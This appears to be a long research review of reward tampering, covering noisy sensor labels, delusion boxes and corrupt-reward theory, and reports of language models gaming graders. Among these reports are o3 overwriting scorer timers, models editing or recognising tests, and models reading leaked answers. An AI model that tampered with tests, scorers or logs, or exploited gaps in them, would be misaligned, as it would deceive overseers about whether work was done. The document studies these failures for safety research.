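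A broader rule, "the camera is always honest", would forbid the effect. It covers every way of looping the camera, including those the thief uses and those nobody has thought of. But "honest" describes the camera's hidden state. In the original vault, a checker can infer that state from the log because only "loop" changes it. Once the thief can reach the camera, the history "guard, diamond, wait, diamond, …" is compatible with both an honest camera and a looped one, so whatever computes the proposition "honest" can be wrong.

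## Where do the propositions come from, and what if their detector is wrong?

In a simulated vault, the labelling function can look up whether "honest" and "diamond" are true in the program's memory, but in a real vault another component has to infer this from sensor data, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### From true labels to a detector

The simplest substitute is a hand-written rule, such as "'diamond' is true if the scale under the pedestal reads at least 50 grams". Another is a classifier trained on images that people have labelled. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) add in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* that a designer can train the labeller online, together with the agent.

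A general vision-language model can answer questions about an image without any training for the task. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures of a small driving world and asked for the colour of the cell the agent was in. Its answers tracked the agent's progress nearly as well as a classifier trained on the simulator's true labels.

All these substitutes take observations as input. Suppose the owner trains an agent on the formula "always diamond" in a simulated vault, with true labels for "diamond", and then installs it in the building, where an image classifier supplies the labels. The formula is the same, but "diamond" now refers to the footage, so looping the footage satisfies the formula as long as the classifier recognises the diamond in the replayed image.

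If the owner freezes the agent's policy after training, the agent may well keep guarding, because looping earned less in the simulator. But the owner can no longer use the formula to confirm that it does, and any further training on the classifier's labels would favour looping. In Li and colleagues' framework, the agent likewise learns from true rewards, then acts without the true labelling function once it is deployed.

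### The oracle assumption

Most research on reward machines avoids this problem by assuming a perfect labelling function, which Parac and colleagues call an oracle. They find the assumption in methods that learn reward machines by logic programming, program synthesis, discrete optimisation and several other techniques.

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022), Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues describe two ways an agent could know which propositions hold. It could have a map of where each one holds, or it could read them from sensors that are always right. They consider both unrealistic, since an agent in an unfamiliar place has no map and real sensors miss or misclassify things.

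Their example is an office with two rows of five cells. The agent walks along the top row, picks up coffee in the second cell, continues to the fourth and steps down into the office. The true labels are none, coffee, none, none, office, and the run receives a reward of 1. A faulty detector reports an obstacle together with the coffee, and an office one cell too early. The reward machine treats the obstacle as a failure at the second step, so it gives the successful run a reward of 0.

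Verginis and colleagues point out that no other reward machine over these labels would get the rewards right either. Suppose that walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Then an agent that reaches the fourth cell and walks into the wall instead of stepping down produces the same faulty labels as the successful run. The task therefore can't be specified over these labels, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

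### From a reading to a belief

Parac and colleagues replace the oracle in several steps. First, a noisy labelling function returns a probability for each proposition instead of true or false. One way to get that probability is from a sensor with a known error rate. In their example, two of the 108 cells in an office grid have coffee machines, and the sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives

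P(coffee | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Even a 99% accurate sensor leaves a lot of doubt here, because so many cells without coffee can produce a false alarm.

Next, the agent keeps a belief over the states of the reward machine. If b(u) is the probability that the machine is in state u, the update is

b′(u′) = Σ P(L) b(u),

where the sum runs over every machine state u and set of propositions L that would move the machine from u to u′. In the coffee task, the agent starts almost certain that it is in u₀, "no coffee yet". After one report of coffee, it gives 0.35 to u₀ and 0.65 to u₁, "has coffee".

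The training algorithm then computes the reward from the belief. At each step, the reward is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, apart from a tiny starting value. So the agent can increase its reward by making the belief in success too high or the belief in failure too low.

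That can happen without tampering, because the update treats each reading as fresh evidence. Suppose the agent stays on the coffee cell by walking into a wall, and the sensor keeps returning the same report. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it made little difference in their experiments.

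Li and colleagues found that it could make a large difference. They compared three ways to track the machine's state:

- "Naive" tracking accepts the most likely label and forgets the doubt.
- "Independent belief updating" uses the rule above.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history. In most of the experiments this was a recurrent neural network, trained on the true machine states.

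In the gold-mining example, the robot thinks one cell has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig as independent, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs in that cell, which is 0.51 after two digs. But either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the correct probability stays at 0.3.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the gold mine, two small grid worlds with image observations, and a robotics simulation. In all but the gold mine, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. They also ran an agent that had access to the true labels, as an upper bound, and another with memory but no reward machine. Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as the agent with true labels in every environment. The agent without a reward machine made little progress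 in any of them.

The other two methods failed on different tasks. In a kitchen task, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer, where it cannot see which of three chores somebody has already done. Each chore has a 1/3 probability of being done. Under independent updating, the belief that a given chore was done reached 98% after ten steps in the foyer, and the robot often never entered the kitchen. Naive tracking worked there because it assumed, without evidence, that every chore still needed doing, which sent the robot in to look.

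In a driving task, naive tracking was the method that failed. The agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the traffic light when it reverses through the junction. Because the light is probably not red, the naive method records that the agent did not run a red light, and the agent learned to reverse through. In the 2022 version of the work, Li and colleagues say a policy might "abuse" this. In the 2024 experiments, though, the agents learned from true rewards, so the wrong labels misled them about their progress but did not increase their rewards.

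Parac and colleagues learned the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples possible true histories from the noisy ones and looks for a simple machine that fits most of them. They tested it on three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world of moving coloured balls, where the agent has to touch the colours in a given order. They compared it with a hand-written correct machine, a learning method that ignores noise, and a recurrent network without a reward machine.

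The sensors had confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. Confidence here is the chance that a reported event has really occurred, rather than the sensor's accuracy at each step. In the 108-cell example, 80% confidence requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time, so the noise is milder than it sounds. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy (or the sensors for the first two, in a task where either could come first).

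Prob-IRM solved the two easier office tasks and all three ball tasks at every noise level, with results close to those of the hand-written machine. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, it did worse with 80% sensors because of one difficult set of maps. The method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. When all the agents had 80% sensors, Prob-IRM performed well on sequences of up to three places, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

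In two further tests, even the correct, hand-written reward machine could not make up for poor labels. When every relevant sensor in the coffee task was noisy, it did worse than the learned machine. False reports gradually raised the probability it assigned to success, which could end the episode too early. Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, and both Prob-IRM and the hand-written machine settled at mediocre performance.

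### Why an error rate does not cover tampering

All these noise models require the designer to describe the detector's errors in advance. But how often an agent encounters an error depends on where it goes.

In a hypothetical world of 1,000 states, the goal holds in ten. A detector reports the goal in all ten, but also in ten other states where the goal does not hold. A visitor who moves at random and spends equal time in every state gets a wrong label on 1% of steps, and half of the goal reports this visitor sees are true.

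An agent that maximises the number of steps labelled "goal" could walk to one of the ten bad states and, if it can stay there, get a wrong label on every step. The ten real goal states would score just as well, so the agent has no reason to prefer them unless they are easier to reach. The detector would still be 99% accurate over all the states.

Keeping a belief about whether it has reached the goal can make the agent's error worse. Suppose the agent treats each report as 50% reliable, which is correct for the random visitor, and treats repeated reports as independent. After k steps, its belief that it has reached the goal is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which passes 99% at the seventh step even though the true probability is zero.

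A better detector helps less than its accuracy suggests. Cutting the number of bad states from ten to one lowers the random visitor's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, so a random search takes about 1,000 steps to find a bad state instead of 100. But an agent that finds the remaining bad state can still get a wrong label on every step.

The agent in this example has not changed the detector. Tampering can be modeled the same way if each state also describes the condition of the sensors. In the vault, "gone, looped" is a state in which the camera is wrong, and "loop" is an action that can lead to it. The camera's error rate would be zero if it were measured only on agents that guard.

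A POMDP can model this, because the probability of each reading can depend on the camera's condition. The mistake is to measure an error rate under one kind of behaviour and apply it to another. Temporal dependency modelling could avoid this mistake, but its training data would have to include correctly labelled examples of tampering.

Random behaviour might not supply such data. Suppose a tampering method needs six particular commands in a row, and the agent has ten commands to choose from. A random policy produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. The training set for Li and colleagues' driving task had 103,000 steps, so it would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including the sequence.

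A designer could instead keep retraining the detector on whatever the agent does, as Li and colleagues did in the driving and kitchen tasks. Retraining would soon correct the detector's label for any bad state where the agent settled. But it requires the true label for that state, which is available in a simulator but not to the owner of a real vault.

### What each method takes for granted

The methods differ in what they treat as independent, and each still relies on some signal that contains no errors:

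| Method | Treated as independent | Error-free signal |
|---|---|---|
| Verginis and colleagues | the truth of different propositions in a state, and of propositions in different states | the reward |
| Li and colleagues, independent updating | labels at different steps | the reward during training |
| Li and colleagues, temporal dependency modelling | nothing in the update itself | the reward during training, and true machine states for training the network |
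| Parac and colleagues | each proposition from every sensor except its own, and labels at different steps | whether the episode has ended, and whether it ended in success |

A looped camera feed violates the assumption about steps, because a single act makes every later frame false, and independent updating would count each frame as further confirmation. Parac and colleagues' assumption about sensors also excludes useful evidence. If one sensor detects "diamond" and another detects "camera cable unplugged", a report from the second cannot lower the probability of "diamond", because that probability depends only on the first sensor.

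Verginis and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually learns the task if, after some finite time, the estimated labels are more likely right than wrong. With a looped camera, more readings would not make the labels meet this condition, because they would all repeat the same false image.

The error-free signals are just as important. Parac and colleagues justify them by imagining a supervisor, such as a person, who can accurately judge whether the task is complete. That is reasonable when the task is fetching coffee. In the vault, a supervisor who could judge this accurately would already know whether the diamond was there and would not need the camera.

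### Attacks by outsiders

An outsider can also choose when the errors occur. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) proposes "blinding" attacks, which hide labels from an agent that has already learned to do its task well. The attacker can target particular events or reward-machine transitions and choose the timing. Nodari tested the attacks in three partially observable environments. Parac and colleagues, citing this line of work, say that wrong labels make reward-machine agents perform significantly worse, because the agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong goals.

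The coffee task shows why targeted errors can do more damage than random ones at the same rate. Suppose the agent steps onto the coffee machine three times in a run of 300 steps. An attacker who hides the "coffee" label on those three steps causes an error rate of only 1%, but the reward machine never leaves u₀, so delivering the coffee earns no reward. A sensor that missed coffee at random 1% of the time would miss all three visits in only one run in a million.

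Nodari's attacker wants the agent to fail, so it hides events that happened. An agent that wants a high reward would gain from the opposite error, a label for an event that never happened.

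## Why would an agent fake the observations instead of doing the task?

An agent that can loop the camera undetected still needs a reason to do it. It has one in the original vault, because looping satisfies the image-based formula every time, while guarding satisfies it only 80% of the time.

Looping scores higher than guarding because guarding sometimes fails to keep the diamond safe. If guarding always worked, both actions would score 1 and the agent would have no reason to prefer the loop. Faking the observations can therefore add no more than the gap between the score for honest work and a perfect score. That gap is 0.2 per run here, so the agent would guard if looping reduced its reward by 0.25. The incentive to fake is greatest on the tasks that agents do worst, because the gap is largest there.

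An agent that learns by trial and error gradually shifts from one action to the other. If it loops with probability p, the screen shows a diamond with probability 0.8 + 0.2p, while the diamond survives with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the agent appears to improve because the owner sees the success rate climb from 80% to 100%, but the real success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

### The delusion box

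Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) which kinds of agent would tamper with their own inputs if they had complete control over them. Their agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent, and this program converts each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program at every step.

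They compared four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward contained in its observations | yes | the box can set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined over observations, as early as possible | yes | the box can output the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
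| Prediction-seeking | the number of observations it predicts correctly | yes | the box can output something trivial to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | how many possible environments its history rules out | not consistently | output from its own program says little about the world behind the box |

Of Ring and Orseau's agents, the goal-seeking one is most like an agent that follows a formula over observations. Its payoff halves with every step of delay, so it uses the box to save time. Suppose doing the task takes five steps and the box can produce the same readings in two. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box if it assigns a probability above 2²⁻⁵, or 1/8, to having one.

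For the reinforcement-learning agent, the threshold is 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.8 will use the box by the time it is 83% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.3 will do so by 59%. These are upper limits because they rest on the assumptions least favorable to using the box, which are that trying it earns nothing if it doesn't exist and that honest work in a world without it earns full reward.

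*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only if the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the real environment. Otherwise, pure noise from the box could surprise the agent at least as much as the world does.

This agent would be a poor guard anyway, because it has no particular interest in the diamond and might let a thief in to see what he does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says more generally that the agent's aims are too specialised to help people who want an agent to do a job they choose. The paper also notes that its arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs.

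Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can always give itself full reward, so it can lose that reward only if its code is changed. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

### Can an agent correct for false rewards?

The reinforcement-learning agent takes the reward signal at face value. An agent might do better if it treated the signal as fallible evidence of what its designer wants. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied that possibility using a corrupt-reward MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one addition:

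observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s).

The corruption function C can change the reward differently in each state. In "gone, looped", for example, it turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1. The agent sees its state and the observed reward, but not the true reward.

Without some limit on C, no agent can learn the true reward. The proof pairs each world with an opposite one, in which every true reward r, a value between 0 and 1, becomes 1 − r, and C is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent has identical experiences in both worlds, so it behaves identically. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a high reward in one means a low reward in the other.

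Everitt and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with a policy that knows which world it is in. If any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem and find it unsurprising, because the observed reward then has no connection to the true one.

They next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can fail almost completely. In the worst case they construct, with n states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred states. The agent settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, but that state is the worst one in another possible world with the same observed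 rewards.

This happens because an ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, it never gets evidence of the error. The paper's solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, it might hear stories, watch an expert, or receive a person's careful evaluation of a situation it isn't in.

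Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback the agent receives in them. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, feedback from five states is enough, because at least three of the five must be correct and the agent can take the majority.

In the vault example, a supervisor in the laboratory could rate the description "diamond gone, camera looped" at 0 before anyone has looped the camera. The method assumes that errors in the feedback depend on where the agent is when it gets the feedback, which is reasonable for a broken sensor. But a supervisor who mistakenly thinks that looping is harmless would give the same wrong answer everywhere, so the majority answer would be wrong too.

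### Three places to tamper

The corrupt-reward model covers every source of false reward with one function. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues separate the sources by what the agent interferes with. Besides overwriting the checker or looping the camera, an agent can tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function. If the checker learns from the owner's ratings, the agent might forge them or prevent the owner from giving any. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of reward function tampering, because the agent ends up with a different reward function from the one it should have.

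In one example of feedback tampering, an agent in a grid world should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. Walking past the user would correct the reward function. The agent can get more reward by avoiding the user, changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collecting everything.

A remedy for one kind of tampering may not prevent another. The paper credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with a solution to overwritten reward functions, in which the agent judges every predicted future by its current reward function. A vault agent that did this would gain nothing by replacing the checker with a program that always returned "satisfied", because the current checker would score the predicted footage of an empty pedestal at 0. But the current checker would still give full marks to predicted footage from a looped camera. To address looped footage, the paper considers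 basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the vault, among other remedies.

The paper represents these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect each variable to whatever it can affect. For the vault, the action A₁ has one arrow to S₂, the contents of the vault, and another to Θ₂, the condition of the camera. Both have arrows to the image O₂, which has an arrow to the reward R₂. The agent can therefore affect its reward along two paths:

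A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, by protecting the diamond, and

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂, by looping the camera.

Such a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. If looping succeeded too rarely to beat guarding, the agent would guard, even though the arrows would be the same. If the owner moved the camera's wiring out of the agent's reach, the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ would disappear, and so would any incentive to loop.

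The camera image may also influence the agent's next action. An agent that relies on the same camera to spot thieves would blind itself by looping the footage, which makes tampering less attractive. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the agent and the reward function use different sensors.

### Does the reward stand for the diamond or for the signal?

Even an agent that wants to learn its owner's goal can settle on the wrong one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that plans ahead in an unfamiliar environment and must work out from experience what its rewards are for. It might conclude that a large reward means something in the world pleased its owner. It might also conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased the owner, and "no observation can refute that".

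In the vault, the distal hypothesis is that the agent gets reward for keeping the diamond. The proximal hypothesis is that it gets reward whenever the signal at the end of the chain is high. As long as the agent guards the diamond and the camera shows the real vault, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent's experience can't distinguish them. If the agent loops the camera footage and gets a reward even though the diamond is gone, that contradicts the distal hypothesis and fits the proximal one. If a suspicious owner withholds the reward, that still fits the proximal hypothesis, because the signal was low.

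A rational agent might run this test even if it strongly doubted the proximal hypothesis. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 1% and expects 1,000 runs. It could loop until the first run without a reward and guard from then on. If the distal hypothesis is right, looping brings no reward in 70% of runs, so the test takes about 1.4 runs on average. Each of these yields 0.5 less expected reward than guarding, for a total loss of about 0.7. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.2 in every run, or 200 in total. The expected gain is 0.01 × 200 = 2, well above the expected loss of 0.7.

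The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent can think of explanations for its rewards at least as well as people can, so it considers the proximal hypothesis.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them.
- It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. In the example, a probability below about 0.36% for the proximal one would make the test not worth running.
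- The test is cheap. If one failed loop meant the end of the job, the agent might never try it.
- The agent has enough possible actions that at least one of them interferes with the reward.
- It can overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, which summarises the argument, states this as the assumption that an advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in any game it can win.

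The assumption about bias is especially uncertain. Experience with untampered sensors can't rule out either hypothesis, so the agent's choice depends on which one its design and training make it favour, and the arithmetic above doesn't determine that. The last assumption affects how much harm follows. In an article for The Decoder about the paper, the researchers say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. If the agent only looped the camera feed, its owner would lose a diamond. The researchers' larger claim requires that the agent can also defeat any attempt to take its reward away.

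Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about them. One approach is myopia, where the agent optimizes only for the immediate result of each action. Experimenters had tried a version of it two years earlier.

### Experiments with rewards the agent can move

Most simulated environments deliver rewards over a channel that the agent can't tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulation without such a channel. The simulation stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reward briefly, and moving the other falsifies every reward from then on.

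Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this simulation to compare training methods in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

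Some agents learned from approval instead of reward. At each step, a simulated supervisor scored an action by its long-term value, and the agent maximised the score for that step alone. This allows tampering, because an action can move the blocks just before the agent reads its score.

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and receives a score for the other. Suppose the supervisor scores "guard" at 0.8 and "loop" at 0.3, and looping adds 1 to whatever score the agent reads next. Under ordinary approval, looping gets 1.3, more than guarding's 0.8. Under decoupled approval, looping is equally likely to inflate the score for either action, so guarding still scores 0.5 higher on average.

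| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards over a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

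The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents mostly collected apples, but tampered when their route took them past the blocks. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its rate is the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate.

Uesato and colleagues first tested the detector on a standard agent that was not used to train it, and it flagged every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty. That agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

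Most of these results come from two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. Switching from reward to approval therefore made the agent short-sighted and also gave it good advice about every action, so we can't count the whole drop from 78% to 18% or 26% as evidence for myopia.

Decoupled approval's guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts the scores for all actions by the same amount. Looping the camera might not do that, because a supervisor who sees false footage of a safe diamond may come to approve of looping in particular. The supervisor also has to know which actions are good before seeing their results, and the SmartVault's owner often doesn't.

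In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still listed the next step as developing practical, scalable algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible. Much of the later evidence concerns language models, which have, for example, hard-coded the answers to tests used to grade their programs.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

The theoretical arguments so far mostly describe agents that choose actions to maximise reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. During training, reward changes the network in ways that strengthen whatever habits led to it. The trained policy may therefore have learned to guard diamonds without learning to seek the reward that reinforced this habit.

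The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. A policy that guards out of habit doesn't meet this definition, since it would keep guarding even if looping gave more reward. A note from 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the results of its own actions, without using a model of the world to plan.

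One reply is that training can favour tampering regardless of the agent's goals. Uesato and colleagues define an algorithm's incentives by the behaviour it tends to produce, so their definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward. Their approval agent trained with policy gradients tampered three times as often as the one trained on secure rewards, even though it did the task well and was far from a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

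In the vault, the force of this reply depends on whether the agent ever tries looping. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that the essay covers, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the policy loops with probability p, the average update to the log-odds of looping is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.8) = 0.2p(1 − p).

This is always positive, so training favours looping on average. But if p is one in a million, the average push is 250,000 times weaker than at p = 1/2, and it comes entirely from the rare runs where the agent loops. Ten thousand runs have about a 1% chance of including one. If the agent never loops in those runs, each rewarded run of guarding makes looping a little less likely.

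Turner's objection is therefore strongest when tampering is hard to discover by accident. Kumar and colleagues describe conditions that make accidental discovery easier. An agent that issues high-level commands might carry out a complicated act of tampering with a single choice, because one command can set off a long series of smaller actions. The risk also rises if the task requires the agent to handle whatever produces its feedback. For example, an assistant that talks all day to the person who rates it has many chances to discover what sways the ratings.

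It also matters whether the agent keeps learning after deployment. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between choosing actions and learning from feedback, and notes that an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions once people are using it. If such an agent looped the camera by accident, the reward would not make it more likely to do so again, whereas it would for an agent that learned continuously.

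Researchers also favor training methods that produce high scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reward is the optimization target* considered whether this selection pressure could lead to policies that care about reward, and concluded that it was probably too weak. Whether a particular model seeks reward is partly an empirical question, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to study it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

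The objection does not apply to agents that plan explicitly. The SmartVault's AI searches for plans that people would rate highly, so it could tamper without ever having been rewarded for tampering. If its predictor has learned what the camera's wiring does, the search can find the loop before the AI has ever tried it.

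## Do current AI systems tamper with the measurements that judge them?

Some language models tamper with the measurements that judge them, mostly when they write code and automatic tests score the result. The tests play the role of the vault's camera, and they often sit on the same computer the model is working on. A model can tamper with the measurement by editing a test, overwriting the program that computes the score or falsifying a log. It can also leave the measurement intact and exploit a gap in it, for example by copying a leaked answer or writing code that works only on the inputs the tests use. Researchers call both "reward hacking", and in either case they need evidence beyond the score to tell whether the model did the task.

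### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early demonstration in which researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that each rewarded some form of cheating. An early task rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward. They had never trained it to change that function.

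The model rewrote the function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the change in seven of them. A control model, trained only to be helpful, made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If those trials were independent, the control's true rate is very likely below 0.003%, so chance can't explain the difference. A user might have seen only a perfect score, but the researchers could also read a scratchpad in which the model planned, supposedly without oversight.

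Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The result shows that a model can move from mild cheating to tampering, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model it was in training. Even under those conditions, tampering was rare.

### Overwritten scorers in 2025

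A year later, evaluators were finding tampering that nobody had set out to train. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes software tasks that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave to OpenAI's o3. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. The program that o3 wrote exploited a gap in the scoring by searching the scorer's running code for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returning it. The program also tampered with the clock by disabling the synchronisation that the scorer's timer relied on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

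METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, and 8 in 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks:

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Examples | Tampering or gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | 6 of 24 | overwriting the grader's timer; copying its answer | both |
| Build a solver for Rust contest problems | 12 of 28 | replacing the evaluator with one that always reports success; looking for leaked solutions | both |
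| Speed up a training script | 21 of 21 | computing the answer in advance and storing it | gap |
| Hide a message in a list of numbers | 6 of 18 | storing the message in an extra attribute of the list | gap |
| Recover files | 2 of 6 | ignoring the required template | gap |

If the examples are representative, at most 18 of the 47 cases involved tampering. In the rest, the AI system got past a scorer that was working as designed.

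On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then checked those runs by hand. That doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so a faked pass gets the same score as a real one. METR instead had another model read the HCAST transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check.

The cheating wasn't always a misunderstanding. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt of the training-script task left the cheating rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the increase could be due to chance, but neither instruction stopped the cheating.

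### Tests that an honest solution cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses test scores to detect cheating. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and report any flawed test. An honest solution fails the altered tests, so a pass is evidence of cheating. An owner who wants the task done can't use this method, because they need tests that an honest solution can pass, and a cheat could then be mistaken for an honest success.

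On altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong. It passed 54% when the tests contradicted each other. In the second version, Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used three other methods:

- Some programs recognised a particular test and returned the answer it wanted.
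- Some counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer on the second call.
- Some returned an object that claimed to be equal to anything.

The first two exploit gaps. The third is closer to tampering because it corrupts the comparison the test relies on, even though it leaves the test file unchanged.

Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, but not from recognising them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

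Prompts also made a large difference. On a set of shorter programming problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, similar instructions only reduced it from 66% to 54%, but letting the model stop and ask for a human brought it down to 9%.

Newer models still show this behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports cheating rates of 78% to 100% for four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench.

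### Leaked answers

Roth and colleagues also built their own test, in which a model cheats by reading files rather than changing them. They put a folder containing the reference solution and the scoring tests into each of 89 tasks, and installed file watchers that recorded any access. The watchers detect access without relying on anyone's reading of a transcript or on the model's account of what it did.

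When given no warning, the five models tested opened those files in 23% to 48% of runs. Opening them isn't always clear misconduct. The notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it.

A general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities reduced the share of runs in which four of the models opened the folder to between 12% and 25%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 60%. Under an explicit ban on reading the folder, three models never opened it, while Gemini still did in 16% of runs. In one run under the ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to *run* the forbidden files, since the rule mentioned only reading them. A list of forbidden commands for the vault would likewise rule out only the commands it named.

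*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 bugs in large open-source projects. It removed the answers by blocking network access and leaving out later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for the answers. Some searched the project's history for the future fix, then the version-control system's internal storage, then the whole disk. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, and its only flagged act was to inspect installed packages, which was a normal part of the task.

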